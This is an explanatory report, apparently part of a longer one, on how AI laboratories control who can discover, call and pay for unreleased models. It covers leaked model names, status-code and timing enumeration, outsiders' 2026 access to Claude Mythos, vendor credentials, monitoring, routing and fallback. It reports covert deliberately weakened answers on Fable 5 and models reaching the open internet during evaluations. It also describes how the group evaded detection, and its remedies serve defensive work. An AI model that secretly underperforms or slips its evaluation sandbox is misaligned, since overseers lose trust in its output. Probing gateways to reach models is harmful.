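If users did reach GPT-5.5, OpenAI may have let anyone with a valid account call it, and customers hadn't done so only because it wasn't on the menu. With a separate routing check, they would have seen the names but received errors when they tried to use the models. Alternatively, one mistaken change may have both added the models to the menu and given those accounts permission to call them, which is a risk when a single grant controls both. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, quotes a user who guessed that OpenAI had accidentally deployed an internal test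 environment to the public, which would fit either explanation.

Codex can leave a model out of its menu, but that does not keep the model's name secret. Documentation hosted by Mintlify describes a "hidden" flag that removes a model from the default menu and an "includeHidden" option that returns it anyway. OpenClaw, an AI agent program that can run on Codex, tried this option without logging in and received a list with GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it marked as hidden. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 by then, so the test exposed no secret, but the same flag would not hide Heron. OpenClaw also warns its users that a model's presence in the list doesn't prove that their account may use it.

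GPT-5.5 was exposed only about a day before its launch, and OpenAI may have welcomed the attention. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the company leaked the names on purpose, but gives no evidence for it. Any prompts that the model answered also used some of OpenAI's compute, though nobody has published how much. Exposing the other names probably did more harm, because those models were not about to launch. KOCPC's list includes "Heisenberg", with a description that identifies it as a model for life sciences research. The description of Arcanine, which mentions a "legendary appetite for starches", reveals much less about the model.

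### Errors that confirm a guess

An outsider may not need a leaked list of model names if the server's responses reveal which guesses are correct. Programs usually reach a model over HTTP, the web's protocol, and each HTTP response includes a numeric status code. A 401 means the request lacks valid credentials. A 403, "Forbidden", means the server could interpret the request but refused it. A 404, "Not Found", normally means nothing exists at that address.

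The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, allows a server to answer 404 instead of 403 to hide a forbidden resource. The standard defines 404 to mean that the server either found nothing or will not disclose that the resource exists. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, describes the same option, and GitHub uses it for private repositories.

Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* turns the option into a rule for the state's websites: return 403 if the user is allowed to know that the restricted resource exists, and 404 if not. A laboratory could apply almost the same rule to models. A finance analyst who has discovery permission for Heron but no routing permission would get a 403, so she would know to request access. Everyone without discovery permission would get a 404. The gateway therefore has to check both permissions to choose the right error, which is a good argument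 for having one service decide them.

MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the flaw that this rule prevents as *CWE-204* in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers products whose differing responses reveal internal information to people who should not have it. Its example is a login page that reports "unknown username" for an invalid username and "incorrect password" for a valid username with the wrong password. An attacker can try usernames until the message changes, and then needs only the password. MITRE recommends using the same message for both failures.

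A single error message may not be enough to show whether a service has this flaw. *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a Codex error message that GPT-5.4 "is not supported when using Codex with a ChatGPT account". This message confirms that the model exists only if Codex returns a different error for invented names.

### Ten guesses against two designs

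Suppose the laboratory that built Heron has named its released models after water birds. An outsider with an ordinary customer account tries ten more bird names: bittern, crane, curlew, flamingo, heron, ibis, pelican, plover, spoonbill and swan. Heron and Ibis are unreleased models, and the other eight names are unused. Based on past launches, he thinks each name has a one in five chance of belonging to an unreleased model.

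In design A, the gateway returns 403 for a real model that he may not use and 404 for a name that doesn't exist, so ten free requests show him which two names are real. In design B, the gateway returns a 404 with the same wording every time. He learns that his account cannot use any of the ten, but each name still has a one in five chance of being real.

He may still tell them apart by timing. Suppose the design B gateway looks up the name first and rejects an unused one after 20 milliseconds. For a real name, it also checks his permission with the decision point, which takes another 15 milliseconds. Random network delays vary by about 30 milliseconds, so he learns very little from one request per name. If he sends 100 requests per name and the delays are independent, the uncertainty in each average falls to about 3 milliseconds (30 divided by the square root of 100), which makes the 15-millisecond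 gap easy to see.

| Names | Design A | Design B | Average time in design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, Ibis | 403 Forbidden | 404 Not Found | About 35 ms |
| The other eight | 404 Not Found | 404 Not Found | About 20 ms |

The 1,000 requests would take less than 17 minutes at one per second. Real systems have had this flaw. GCVE's *CWE-204*, a database of vulnerabilities, includes a 2023 case in which the response times of the login function in Piccolo, a software package, revealed which usernames existed.

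One remedy is to add delays so that every response takes equally long, as CVEFeed's *CWE-203* suggests for a related weakness. The delay must cover the slowest lookup, and it slows down every failed request. It would be better for the gateway to search only the list of models that the caller is allowed to know about. Heron and "pelican" would both be missing from the outsider's list, so the gateway would do the same work for each.

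The gateway should check whether the requested name was real for the audit log only after it sends the response, because checking earlier would bring back the timing difference. A limit on failed requests would also help, because few honest customers send requests for ten unavailable models 100 times each.

### Whether hidden names are worth protecting

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. A model name makes a poor password and cannot replace a routing check, because many people share the name and changing it after a leak means changing every program that uses it.

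Secrecy also causes problems for legitimate users. A customer who gets a 404 can't tell whether the model is forbidden, the name is misspelled or the service has a fault. On the day GPT-5.5 launched, IsDown's *Elevated errors in Codex* (2026) recorded about two hours in which some users received "not found" errors for a model they were supposed to have. A laboratory that uses 404s to hide models is likely to confuse more customers and take longer to diagnose such faults. Hiding names from its own employees causes more difficulty, because they need to discuss the models they work on. A later section covers that problem.

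Disclosure can still do harm when every routing check works. Potential attackers could learn from the Anthropic drafts that a particular model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and so worth the effort of stealing or misusing. An exact model name also helps someone who already holds a stolen key or wants to trick an employee by posing as a colleague.

Neither Nolan nor The Decoder reports a price that moved because of the Anthropic leak, but such leaks could plausibly affect markets. The Decoder reported in March that both Anthropic and OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public later in the year, and news of a much stronger model could change what investors would pay for them. It could also move competitors' shares. Someone who had seen a model's name in a menu could bet on its launch date in a prediction market.

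The best documented harm is that the leaks revealed strategy, mostly through the text around the names. A competitor would have learned almost nothing from the name "Capybara" alone, but the draft announcement described the model's strengths, costs and first customers. Hiding a version number that will be public next week is hardly worth rewriting a code proposal seven times. Laboratories should therefore protect descriptions and launch plans more carefully than names, especially for models that are months from release.

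Once a laboratory has recorded who may know about Heron, it takes little work to leave the model out of the catalogue's response and return a uniform 404. But the routing check has to come first. A laboratory can test it by giving a security tester an ordinary customer account and the complete list of internal model names. If any of the tester's requests reaches an unreleased model, the laboratory has been relying only on the names staying secret.

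## Outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026, members of a private chat group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without permission. Anthropic had just announced the model, so the group knew it existed, but they had to work out where to send their requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, relying on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. Most other accounts retell Bloomberg's, so their agreement with it adds little evidence.

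### From a contractor's account to Mythos

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and mentions around 40 other organisations with access.

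The group collected information about unreleased models in a private channel on the chat service Discord, and used bots to search GitHub and similar sites for details that laboratories had left exposed. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length from Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. Bloomberg's source worked for one of Anthropic's contractors and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The source got this permission from a company for which they had evaluated Anthropic's models. Bloomberg did not name the company for security reasons.

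The group guessed the model's location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. According to the source, that format had been revealed by a data breach at Mercor, a startup that produces training data for several laboratories. Clubic's *Claude Mythos* dates the breach to 27 March and reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers got in through a compromise of the gateway software LiteLLM. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. Nobody has reported that the stolen data included the address of Mythos, so the format was apparently enough for the group to find it.

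Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) adds that the group tried several ways to gain access before one worked. The group succeeded on the day of the announcement, so it must have made all its attempts within hours, unless some began after the draft announcements revealed the model's name in March.

Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly from then on, for tasks such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access but can't show how it got in or what it asked the model on other days. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* points out that the claim of harmless use rests on the group's own word. The source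 had supplied the contractor's access, and so had a reason to play down what the group did with it.

Anthropic has confirmed much less. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it said on 22 April that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The contractor's role, the use of the Mercor data and the guess all come from Bloomberg's source. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor appears to have published a fuller account since, so the cause, the number of users, the date their access ended and any remedy are still unknown.

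### Conflicts between the accounts

Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) claims that outsiders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). The extract on Slashdot mentions no shared keys and describes one person's permission, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* refers to one member's credentials. Hackread may have seen a part of Bloomberg's article that others did not quote, or it may have misreported the story. Even if the contractor had a personal login, nobody has explained how the rest of the group used it. The contractor may have given them the password or submitted their prompts for them.

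The accounts also differ on whether the contractor should still have had access. The Next Web describes the person as currently employed by a contractor. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) stresses that the credentials still worked, implying that they should already have been revoked, but it also misdates the launch to 10 April, three days after it happened. Bloomberg wrote in the present tense that its source "has permission", so this probably wasn't an account that somebody had forgotten to close.

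No published account establishes that the contractor put a different model name into an ordinary request, though that may be what happened. Kyars (2026) compared the early reports in a blog post, *Mythos*, and found no credible source for the web address, the model's internal name or the API route. The "location" could have been any of these.

Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the group had done so before Mythos, while Hackread says there is no confirmed evidence for it. This is the most important open question about scope. If the claim is true, the weakness was older than Mythos and probably affected everything reachable from the vendor environment, which is much worse than one wrong setting on a new model.

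A further claim appeared under the name of ShinyHunters, another hacking group. Botcrawl's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos fell into the wrong hands* describes screenshots that supposedly came from internal systems linked to Mythos. The screenshots are unverified and concern a different kind of access from the one Bloomberg reported.

### Which permission failed

Anthropic wanted people to know about Mythos and kept only the model's location secret, so discovery permission had little to do with the outsiders' access. A less predictable location would have slowed the group down. Suppose the address of Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, consists of the name, one of four usual endings and a date within the past 60 days. An outsider then has 240 addresses to try, which takes four hours at one a minute. If the laboratory replaced the ending and date with ten random letters and digits,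 there would be about 3.7 million billion possibilities. An address that nobody could guess can still leak, as a name can.

Routing permission seems to have failed, because a contractor who had permission to evaluate some models could call one that nobody had assigned them. The published facts fit at least two explanations. The vendor environment may have checked only that the caller was a valid contractor and then accepted any model the caller could name, which is roughly how Kyars reads the case. Alternatively, Anthropic may have opened Mythos to an existing group for preview models and hoped that none of its members would look for it, as a Slashdot commenter suspects. In that case, the system did check the contractor's permission for Mythos, and the contractor passed.

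These faults need different repairs. A check on the person and the model, made on every request, would fix the first. It would do nothing about an overly broad group, because the check would faithfully apply a bad list. There the remedy is to start each new restricted model with an empty list and add people to it by name. (A third possibility is that the contractor was properly assigned to Mythos and simply let friends in, but then there would have been no need to guess where it was.)

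Compute permission could have been a second barrier. If the vendor's quota for Mythos had been zero, the scheduler would have rejected the work even after the request got through. An ordinary spending limit probably would not have stopped the group. If it had five members who each sent 40 requests a day, those 200 requests would cost no more than one engineer's daily use in the earlier example.

Almost everyone was allowed to know about Mythos, but very few people were allowed to use it. A single grant cannot make that distinction, so the case fits poorly with Kyars's conclusion that who can discover a model, who can route requests to it and who can spend tokens on it are one question. He is right, though, that authorization has to answer all three.

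### How access passes through a vendor

Laboratories need people to test models before release, so they give contractors access. *Anthropic*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published document on the tests and risks of Mythos, mentions outside data-work platforms that supply people for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The laboratory seldom chooses these people itself. It delegates access by giving a vendor certain rights that the vendor can pass on.

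In a typical arrangement, a manager at the laboratory decides that a vendor may test Heron. A project lead at the vendor picks 30 evaluators, and the vendor's administrator sets up their accounts. Each step should grant the same rights as the step before it, or fewer. If the laboratory approved the vendor for Heron alone, the vendor should be unable to give anyone access to Ibis, the laboratory's other unreleased model, even by mistake. The laboratory can ensure this only if its own systems enforce the limit.

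What the laboratory can enforce depends on how the evaluators identify themselves.

| Arrangement | What the laboratory sees | How it removes one evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's system sends every request with one shared key | The vendor | It must ask the vendor or cut off all 30 |
| The vendor's login system vouches for each evaluator | The vendor and the person | It blocks that person at its own gateway |
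| The laboratory issues each evaluator an account | The person | It closes the account |

A shared key is the easiest option to set up but gives the laboratory the least control. The laboratory has the most control with individual accounts, but it then has to manage them for people it doesn't know, who change jobs without telling it. Federation, in which each person signs in through the vendor's login system, is usually the best compromise. The vendor keeps track of who works there and the laboratory decides what each person may use, though it still has to trust the vendor to check identities properly.

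Revocation must pass through the same chain, and it can be slow. Suppose an evaluator leaves on a Friday, just after the vendor has sent the laboratory its weekly list of departures. The vendor reports the departure seven days later, the laboratory takes a day to process it, and a session opened just before then lasts another 12 hours. The former evaluator keeps access for eight and a half days, enough for 1,700 requests at the group's assumed pace. With federation and one-hour sessions, access would end within an hour of the vendor closing the account, though the laboratory would still depend on the vendor to close it promptly.

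Access to a model can also be withdrawn unevenly across organisations. In June 2026 a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their preview access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. The difference may have been deliberate, but it suggests that access to Mythos consisted of several separate grants. A laboratory that wants to end all of them at once needs a record of each.

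The Next Web describes the April incident as exploiting a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's, and calls it a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. This may be too generous to Anthropic, because the model presumably ran on machines that Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled, where Anthropic could have checked the requests as they arrived. A laboratory can rely on a vendor to verify who users are and still decide for itself which models they may call.

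*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends securing previews of frontier models as rigorously as production systems, including regular access reviews and proper removal of departing contractors. It also quotes Summer Fowler, an IANS adviser, who recommends keeping vendors' environments separate from one another. These measures are sensible, but because the contractor was entitled to an account, a review might well have found nothing wrong unless the reviewer checked which models the account could call.

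### What monitoring could have noticed

Simple websites were a clever choice of task. A cyberattack filter would not flag them, and in a vendor environment they look like the ordinary tasks that evaluators are paid to try on new models.

Suppose a vendor's evaluators send 50,000 harmless requests a day and the group adds 200 more. A content filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would raise about 502 alerts, two of them from the group. An analyst who read them all would have no reason to pick out those two. A rule that flags every call to a model not assigned to the caller would catch all 200 of the group's requests, whatever they contained.

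But a laboratory that has the list of assignments needed for that alert could use it to refuse the requests. The alert is mainly useful for testing whether the refusals work, or for a few days while staff correct the list. Monitoring matters more when an approved evaluator shares a login, because every request then passes the check. Signs of sharing would include several devices on one account, simultaneous sessions in two cities, or use around the clock. If the contractor relayed everyone's prompts through one laptop, most of these signs would disappear, though the account might still stand out for building an unusual number of websites.

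The group's earlier attempts might have been easier to spot than its successful requests. If it tried several wrong addresses on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could have used a log of refused calls to trace those attempts to the contractor's account on the first day. But Security Boulevard doesn't describe the attempts, and some may never have reached Anthropic.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that laboratories need deception infrastructure, meaning decoys that no legitimate user has reason to touch. His company sells such infrastructure, but the idea suits this case well. A laboratory could set up false models at a dozen addresses that follow its usual pattern. People guessing addresses would probably hit one soon, and almost nobody else would, so false alarms would be rare. The Discord group might still have avoided the decoys by guessing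 the real address on its first try.

Anthropic has not said whether it noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. Its statement referred to "a report claiming" unauthorised access, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the matter from outside. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a later case, in October 2026, in which outside researchers from a group called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of this activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The two cases don't establish that Anthropic's monitoring improved, because an intruder moving through sales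 and personnel records is probably much more conspicuous than a contractor using a model.

A laboratory can also search its records afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A review on this scale is clearly feasible, but someone has to know what to look for. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

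Searching for the April group would have been simpler, because it requires no judgement about what the prompts meant, only a list of the accounts that called Mythos and a list of the people approved to use it. The search would work even where a customer's contract forbids the laboratory to keep prompts and answers, as long as the laboratory records each call. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product Anthropic has since introduced that combines such a contract with automated monitoring for misuse. Fowler wants the log to record which model someone used and why. The reason is harder to record, because the system can include it only if somebody stated one when the access was approved.

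### What the critics inferred

Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argues that either Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims and this was a colossal failure, or the failure doesn't matter and Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The group's use of the model isn't evidence of exaggeration, because asking for simple websites reveals very little about how well a model can break into computers. The charge of a colossal failure is harder to answer, because the seriousness of the lapse depends on who could have got in by the same route, and a contractor with worse intentions could have done so.

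The site also questions the assumption that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies don't have access too. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, went further and said that China had already breached the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Neither offered evidence. An intelligence agency could plausibly recruit or impersonate a contractor, but the Discord group's success doesn't establish that any agency did. Lindner argued more convincingly that a leak was bound to happen because, by his estimate, thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access.

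Anthropic could check part of this by listing every account that called Mythos before 21 April and confirming whether someone had approved its owner. It does not appear to have published such a check. An agency using an approved employee's login would pass it, and would also have good reason to ask for a few simple websites.

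## Requests routed to a model the user did not choose

The Discord group sought out Mythos deliberately, but people can also reach an unreleased model without trying, or get a weaker model than the one they picked, because the router chooses which model answers. Some providers use routing to keep risky requests away from their strongest models. Laboratories have also used it to test new models on people who did not know which one was answering.

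### How a name becomes a model

A provider can change which model an alias refers to at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models in that family. Another alias, "chat-latest", refers to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and updated it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A program that kept requesting "chat-latest" may therefore have received answers from four versions without any change to its code. OpenAI recommends a named model for production use.

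One alias can stand for several models. GitHub's *Model Alias Format Specification* defines an alias as an ordered list of candidates, which may include other aliases, as well as patterns that match a family of names. If a pattern matches every model with "sonnet" in its name, a new Sonnet model could become a candidate without anyone editing the alias.

Defaults vary between users. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the alias "best" selects a Fable model (the public version of Mythos) for users who have access to one, and the same model as "opus" for everyone else.

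Administrators can limit Claude Code to a list of approved models, but Anthropic warns that the list does not restrict the menu's "Default" option. Even if the list is empty, users can still run the default model for their subscription. Under the usual matching rule, an entry for "claude-opus-5" also permits the later "claude-opus-5-5", so a list can admit models that did not exist when the administrator wrote it. Anthropic's stricter "exact" rule excludes the later model and also applies the list to Default if the list names at least one model or family.

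Routers also redirect requests for operational reasons. If a model fails, a gateway may try the next one on a fallback list. Load balancing spreads requests across several copies of a model, which is harmless as long as every copy runs the same version. But if someone has installed Heron, the invented unreleased model, on one of ten machines, about a tenth of the requests will reach it. Operators can also do this deliberately by sending a fixed share of users, called a test group, to a new version and comparing the results.

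Some routers also choose a model based on the content of the request. A classifier, a small program or model that sorts requests, may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to the strongest model available. If Heron is available to the router, a customer can improve the odds of reaching it by asking a hard question.

### Risky requests at OpenAI

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users fuller access to its models for security work. It accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and companies could apply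 on behalf of a whole team.

When OpenAI began rerouting requests, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about it. OpenAI promised to add the message to its other programs within days. API customers could find the responding model in their request logs, but other users could apparently select GPT-5.3-Codex, get an answer from GPT-5.2 and see no message. OpenAI also applied some checks to whole accounts, so a few security questions could affect unrelated work. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

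Starting with GPT-5.6, users can either wait while a suspicious request gets an additional check or retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model. OpenAI promised that this control would not silently switch models in Codex. It kept account-level checks, so after many risky requests, every request from the account to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra may get the additional check for a while.

Under the rules in force in November 2026, the API returns an error when it blocks suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the company may temporarily suspend access to the model. If a customer's software sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend one person, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI may still reroute requests, since its list of messages that users may see includes a notice that a request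 went to a fallback model.

Trusted Access is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that test systems by attacking them, and it includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to the newer GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classifies as "Critical" for cybersecurity, requires approval beyond Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must have a paid plan and a physical security key.

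Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak and the user switches it on for a request. With older models, an API request that didn't specify a tier got the highest one available to the caller. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards. This is a sensible change because a program that omits the setting by mistake now gets less access than it could have had.

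OpenAI also treats choosing a model and having permission to use a tier as separate. Selecting Red doesn't switch the caller to GPT-6 Cyber or grant access to it. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes an alias that pointed to GPT-5.6 Cyber in September, and callers need separate approval to use it. The company warns that such an alias may point to different models depending on the caller's approved access, and that a model's name alone doesn't grant access. It does not describe where its systems check the caller's approval.

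The list of models is a poor guide to which models a customer may use. It may omit some Daybreak models that approved customers are entitled to call, so OpenAI tells these customers to test their access with a direct request. In April, by contrast, the Codex menu showed users models that OpenAI had not meant to reveal.

### Fallback at Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document that Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that users would get no notice. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, already sent users to a weaker model with a visible message.

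Objections came within hours, including from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed this in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Anthropic's apps now switch models by topic, under the rules in the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

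| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Sensitive biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

The user sees a notice, and a label identifies the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch.

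API customers have to ask for fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a flagged request normally returns a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it. Customers can let Anthropic choose a fallback model or name up to three themselves. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the Fable models and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. All of these fallback models are released, so fallback cannot send a request to an unreleased one.

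Each response names the model that produced it and lists every attempt. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later turns of the conversation straight to the weaker model. Those turns carry no marker for the switch, because no model refused them, so customers who keep records have to read the field that names the answering model.

Fallback also affects compute charges. Anthropic bills for some refusals that come before any output, including those about biology and frontier AI development, so a customer may pay Fable's rates for a request that Fable refused and then Opus's rates for the answer. Each attempt also counts against the limits on the model that ran it.

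Fallback caused particular trouble for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering under Fable's name. Its chart shows a 100% fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, so a Fable score on that test would have at least partly reflected Opus 4.8. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, records both the requested model and the model that answered, and counts the fallbacks in each test item.

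### Code names and silent tests

Fallback gives users a less capable model than the one they requested, while users in a blind test may receive a model that its developer has not yet decided to release.

Laboratories have confirmed that requests on Chatbot Arena went to unreleased models the user had not chosen. Visitors to this public website compare answers from two unnamed models, vote for the better one and then see the names. In April 2024 an unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and similarly named models followed. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, its researcher William Fedus confirmed that a version had been on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. They objected that testing many variants and publishing only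 the best score gives a company an unfair advantage over its rivals.

Visitors to the site know that they are comparing unidentified models, whereas ChatGPT users do not expect to be given one. The evidence that ChatGPT has secretly tested unreleased models on its users is weaker. In September 2025 some users complained that ChatGPT had answered with a different model from the one they had selected. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety system that sent sensitive and emotional messages to other models. The complaints about switching were therefore right, but they are little evidence of secret trials of the next flagship model.

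Claims about such trials usually rest on an impression that ChatGPT or Codex has become faster or cleverer. The "ab" in the internal name that Noles found in March 2026 may have marked a test group, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The model behind "chat-latest" changed often that summer, so ordinary updates explain some of these impressions just as well. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't give reliable evidence, because models often get their own names wrong. The provider's log would show which model served each request, if it records that information.

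### An alias repointed to Heron

Suppose Heron's laboratory sells a released model, Egret, under the alias "wader-latest". Some 2,000 customers may call this alias, and together they send 40,000 requests an hour. At 2 pm an engineer sets up a trial that sends 1% of requests to Heron. She means to apply it to her team's private alias but changes the public one. One customer's request then takes this path:

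1. The customer's program asks for "wader-latest".
2. The gateway asks the decision point whether this customer may call "wader-latest". The answer is yes.
3. The router assigns the request to the 1% group and selects Heron.
4. Heron's server accepts the request because it comes from the router.
5. The gateway logs an approved request for "wader-latest".

Each of these components worked as designed. The gateway checked that the customer was allowed to use the requested name, and nothing checked access again after the router picked a model. If the engineer notices at 5 pm, Heron will have answered 1,200 requests. All 120,000 log entries show the same alias, so the laboratory can't tell which customers received Heron's answers.

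The remedy is to check the customer's access again after the router selects a model. If the customer may not call Heron, the router uses Egret instead, and the customer notices nothing. At 400 requests an hour, or one every nine seconds, the first refusal would appear in the log almost at once, and an alert could reach the engineer while she was still at her desk.

The second check has to cover the exact version that will run. If the router checks Egret and then sends the alias onward, the server may resolve the alias again after someone has changed where it points. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Each model on a fallback list also needs its own check. A published copy of the LiteLLM gateway's source code replaces an alias with the model's name before checking it against the caller's permissions. According to comments in the code, the caller's fallback models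 should be checked too. A laboratory can also remove forbidden models from the candidates before the router chooses, which avoids a series of refusals.

For every request, the log should record the model name requested and the exact version that produced the answer, for example "wader-latest" and "heron-0412". One search would then find the 1,200 answers and the customers who received them.

The engineer who edited the alias in effect gave 2,000 customers routing permission for Heron. Laboratories should therefore require the same approval for repointing a public alias as for opening the new model to everyone who may call the alias. The second check cannot replace that approval, because it will pass every customer's request if someone has carelessly given "all customers" permission to call Heron.

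### The confused deputy

In the example, Heron's server also made a mistake by treating the router's right to call Heron as the customer's. Computer scientists call a program in the router's position a *confused deputy*, a trusted service that uses its own rights for a caller who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. It was allowed to write to a directory that also held the billing records. A user without that right told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

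A router needs permission to call every model because it serves everyone. If the servers check only that a request came from the router, anyone who can influence the router's choice can use models they may not have permission to call, whether by naming an alias, triggering a fallback or asking a hard question. An internal coding tool with one powerful service account has the same weakness, because an engineer who may have no access to Heron can use it through the tool's account.

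To prevent this, the router can forward proof of the original caller's identity, such as a signed token that other programs cannot alter. The decision point approves the request only if both the router and the caller may use Heron. Every service along the way has to forward the token, but older internal tools often don't, which is probably why shared service accounts persist.

Daybreak raises the same problem outside the laboratory. Suppose a security company with Red access builds a chatbot for its own customers and connects it to GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI would see a valid key from an approved project, but nobody would have vetted the people asking for working exploits. OpenAI forbids approved customers from using Daybreak in customer-facing products or passing it on to third parties, though this is mostly a contractual barrier. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from network addresses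 that the customer has registered, but the chatbot's server could easily have one of those. Identifiers for individual users help OpenAI single out a suspicious person if the customer supplies them honestly.

### Blind tests and notice

A laboratory might object that a second check would make blind testing impossible. For a comparison to be fair, people must not know which model they are using, and sometimes must not know that it exists. The objection is serious, because a voter who knows that one answer comes from a famous new model may well favour it.

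But the check only requires that somebody has approved the test. The laboratory can give the test group permission to be routed to Heron without permission to discover it (the design near the end covers this combination in more detail). The router then sends the request to Heron, and the log records both the model's name and its alias, but the user sees only the alias.

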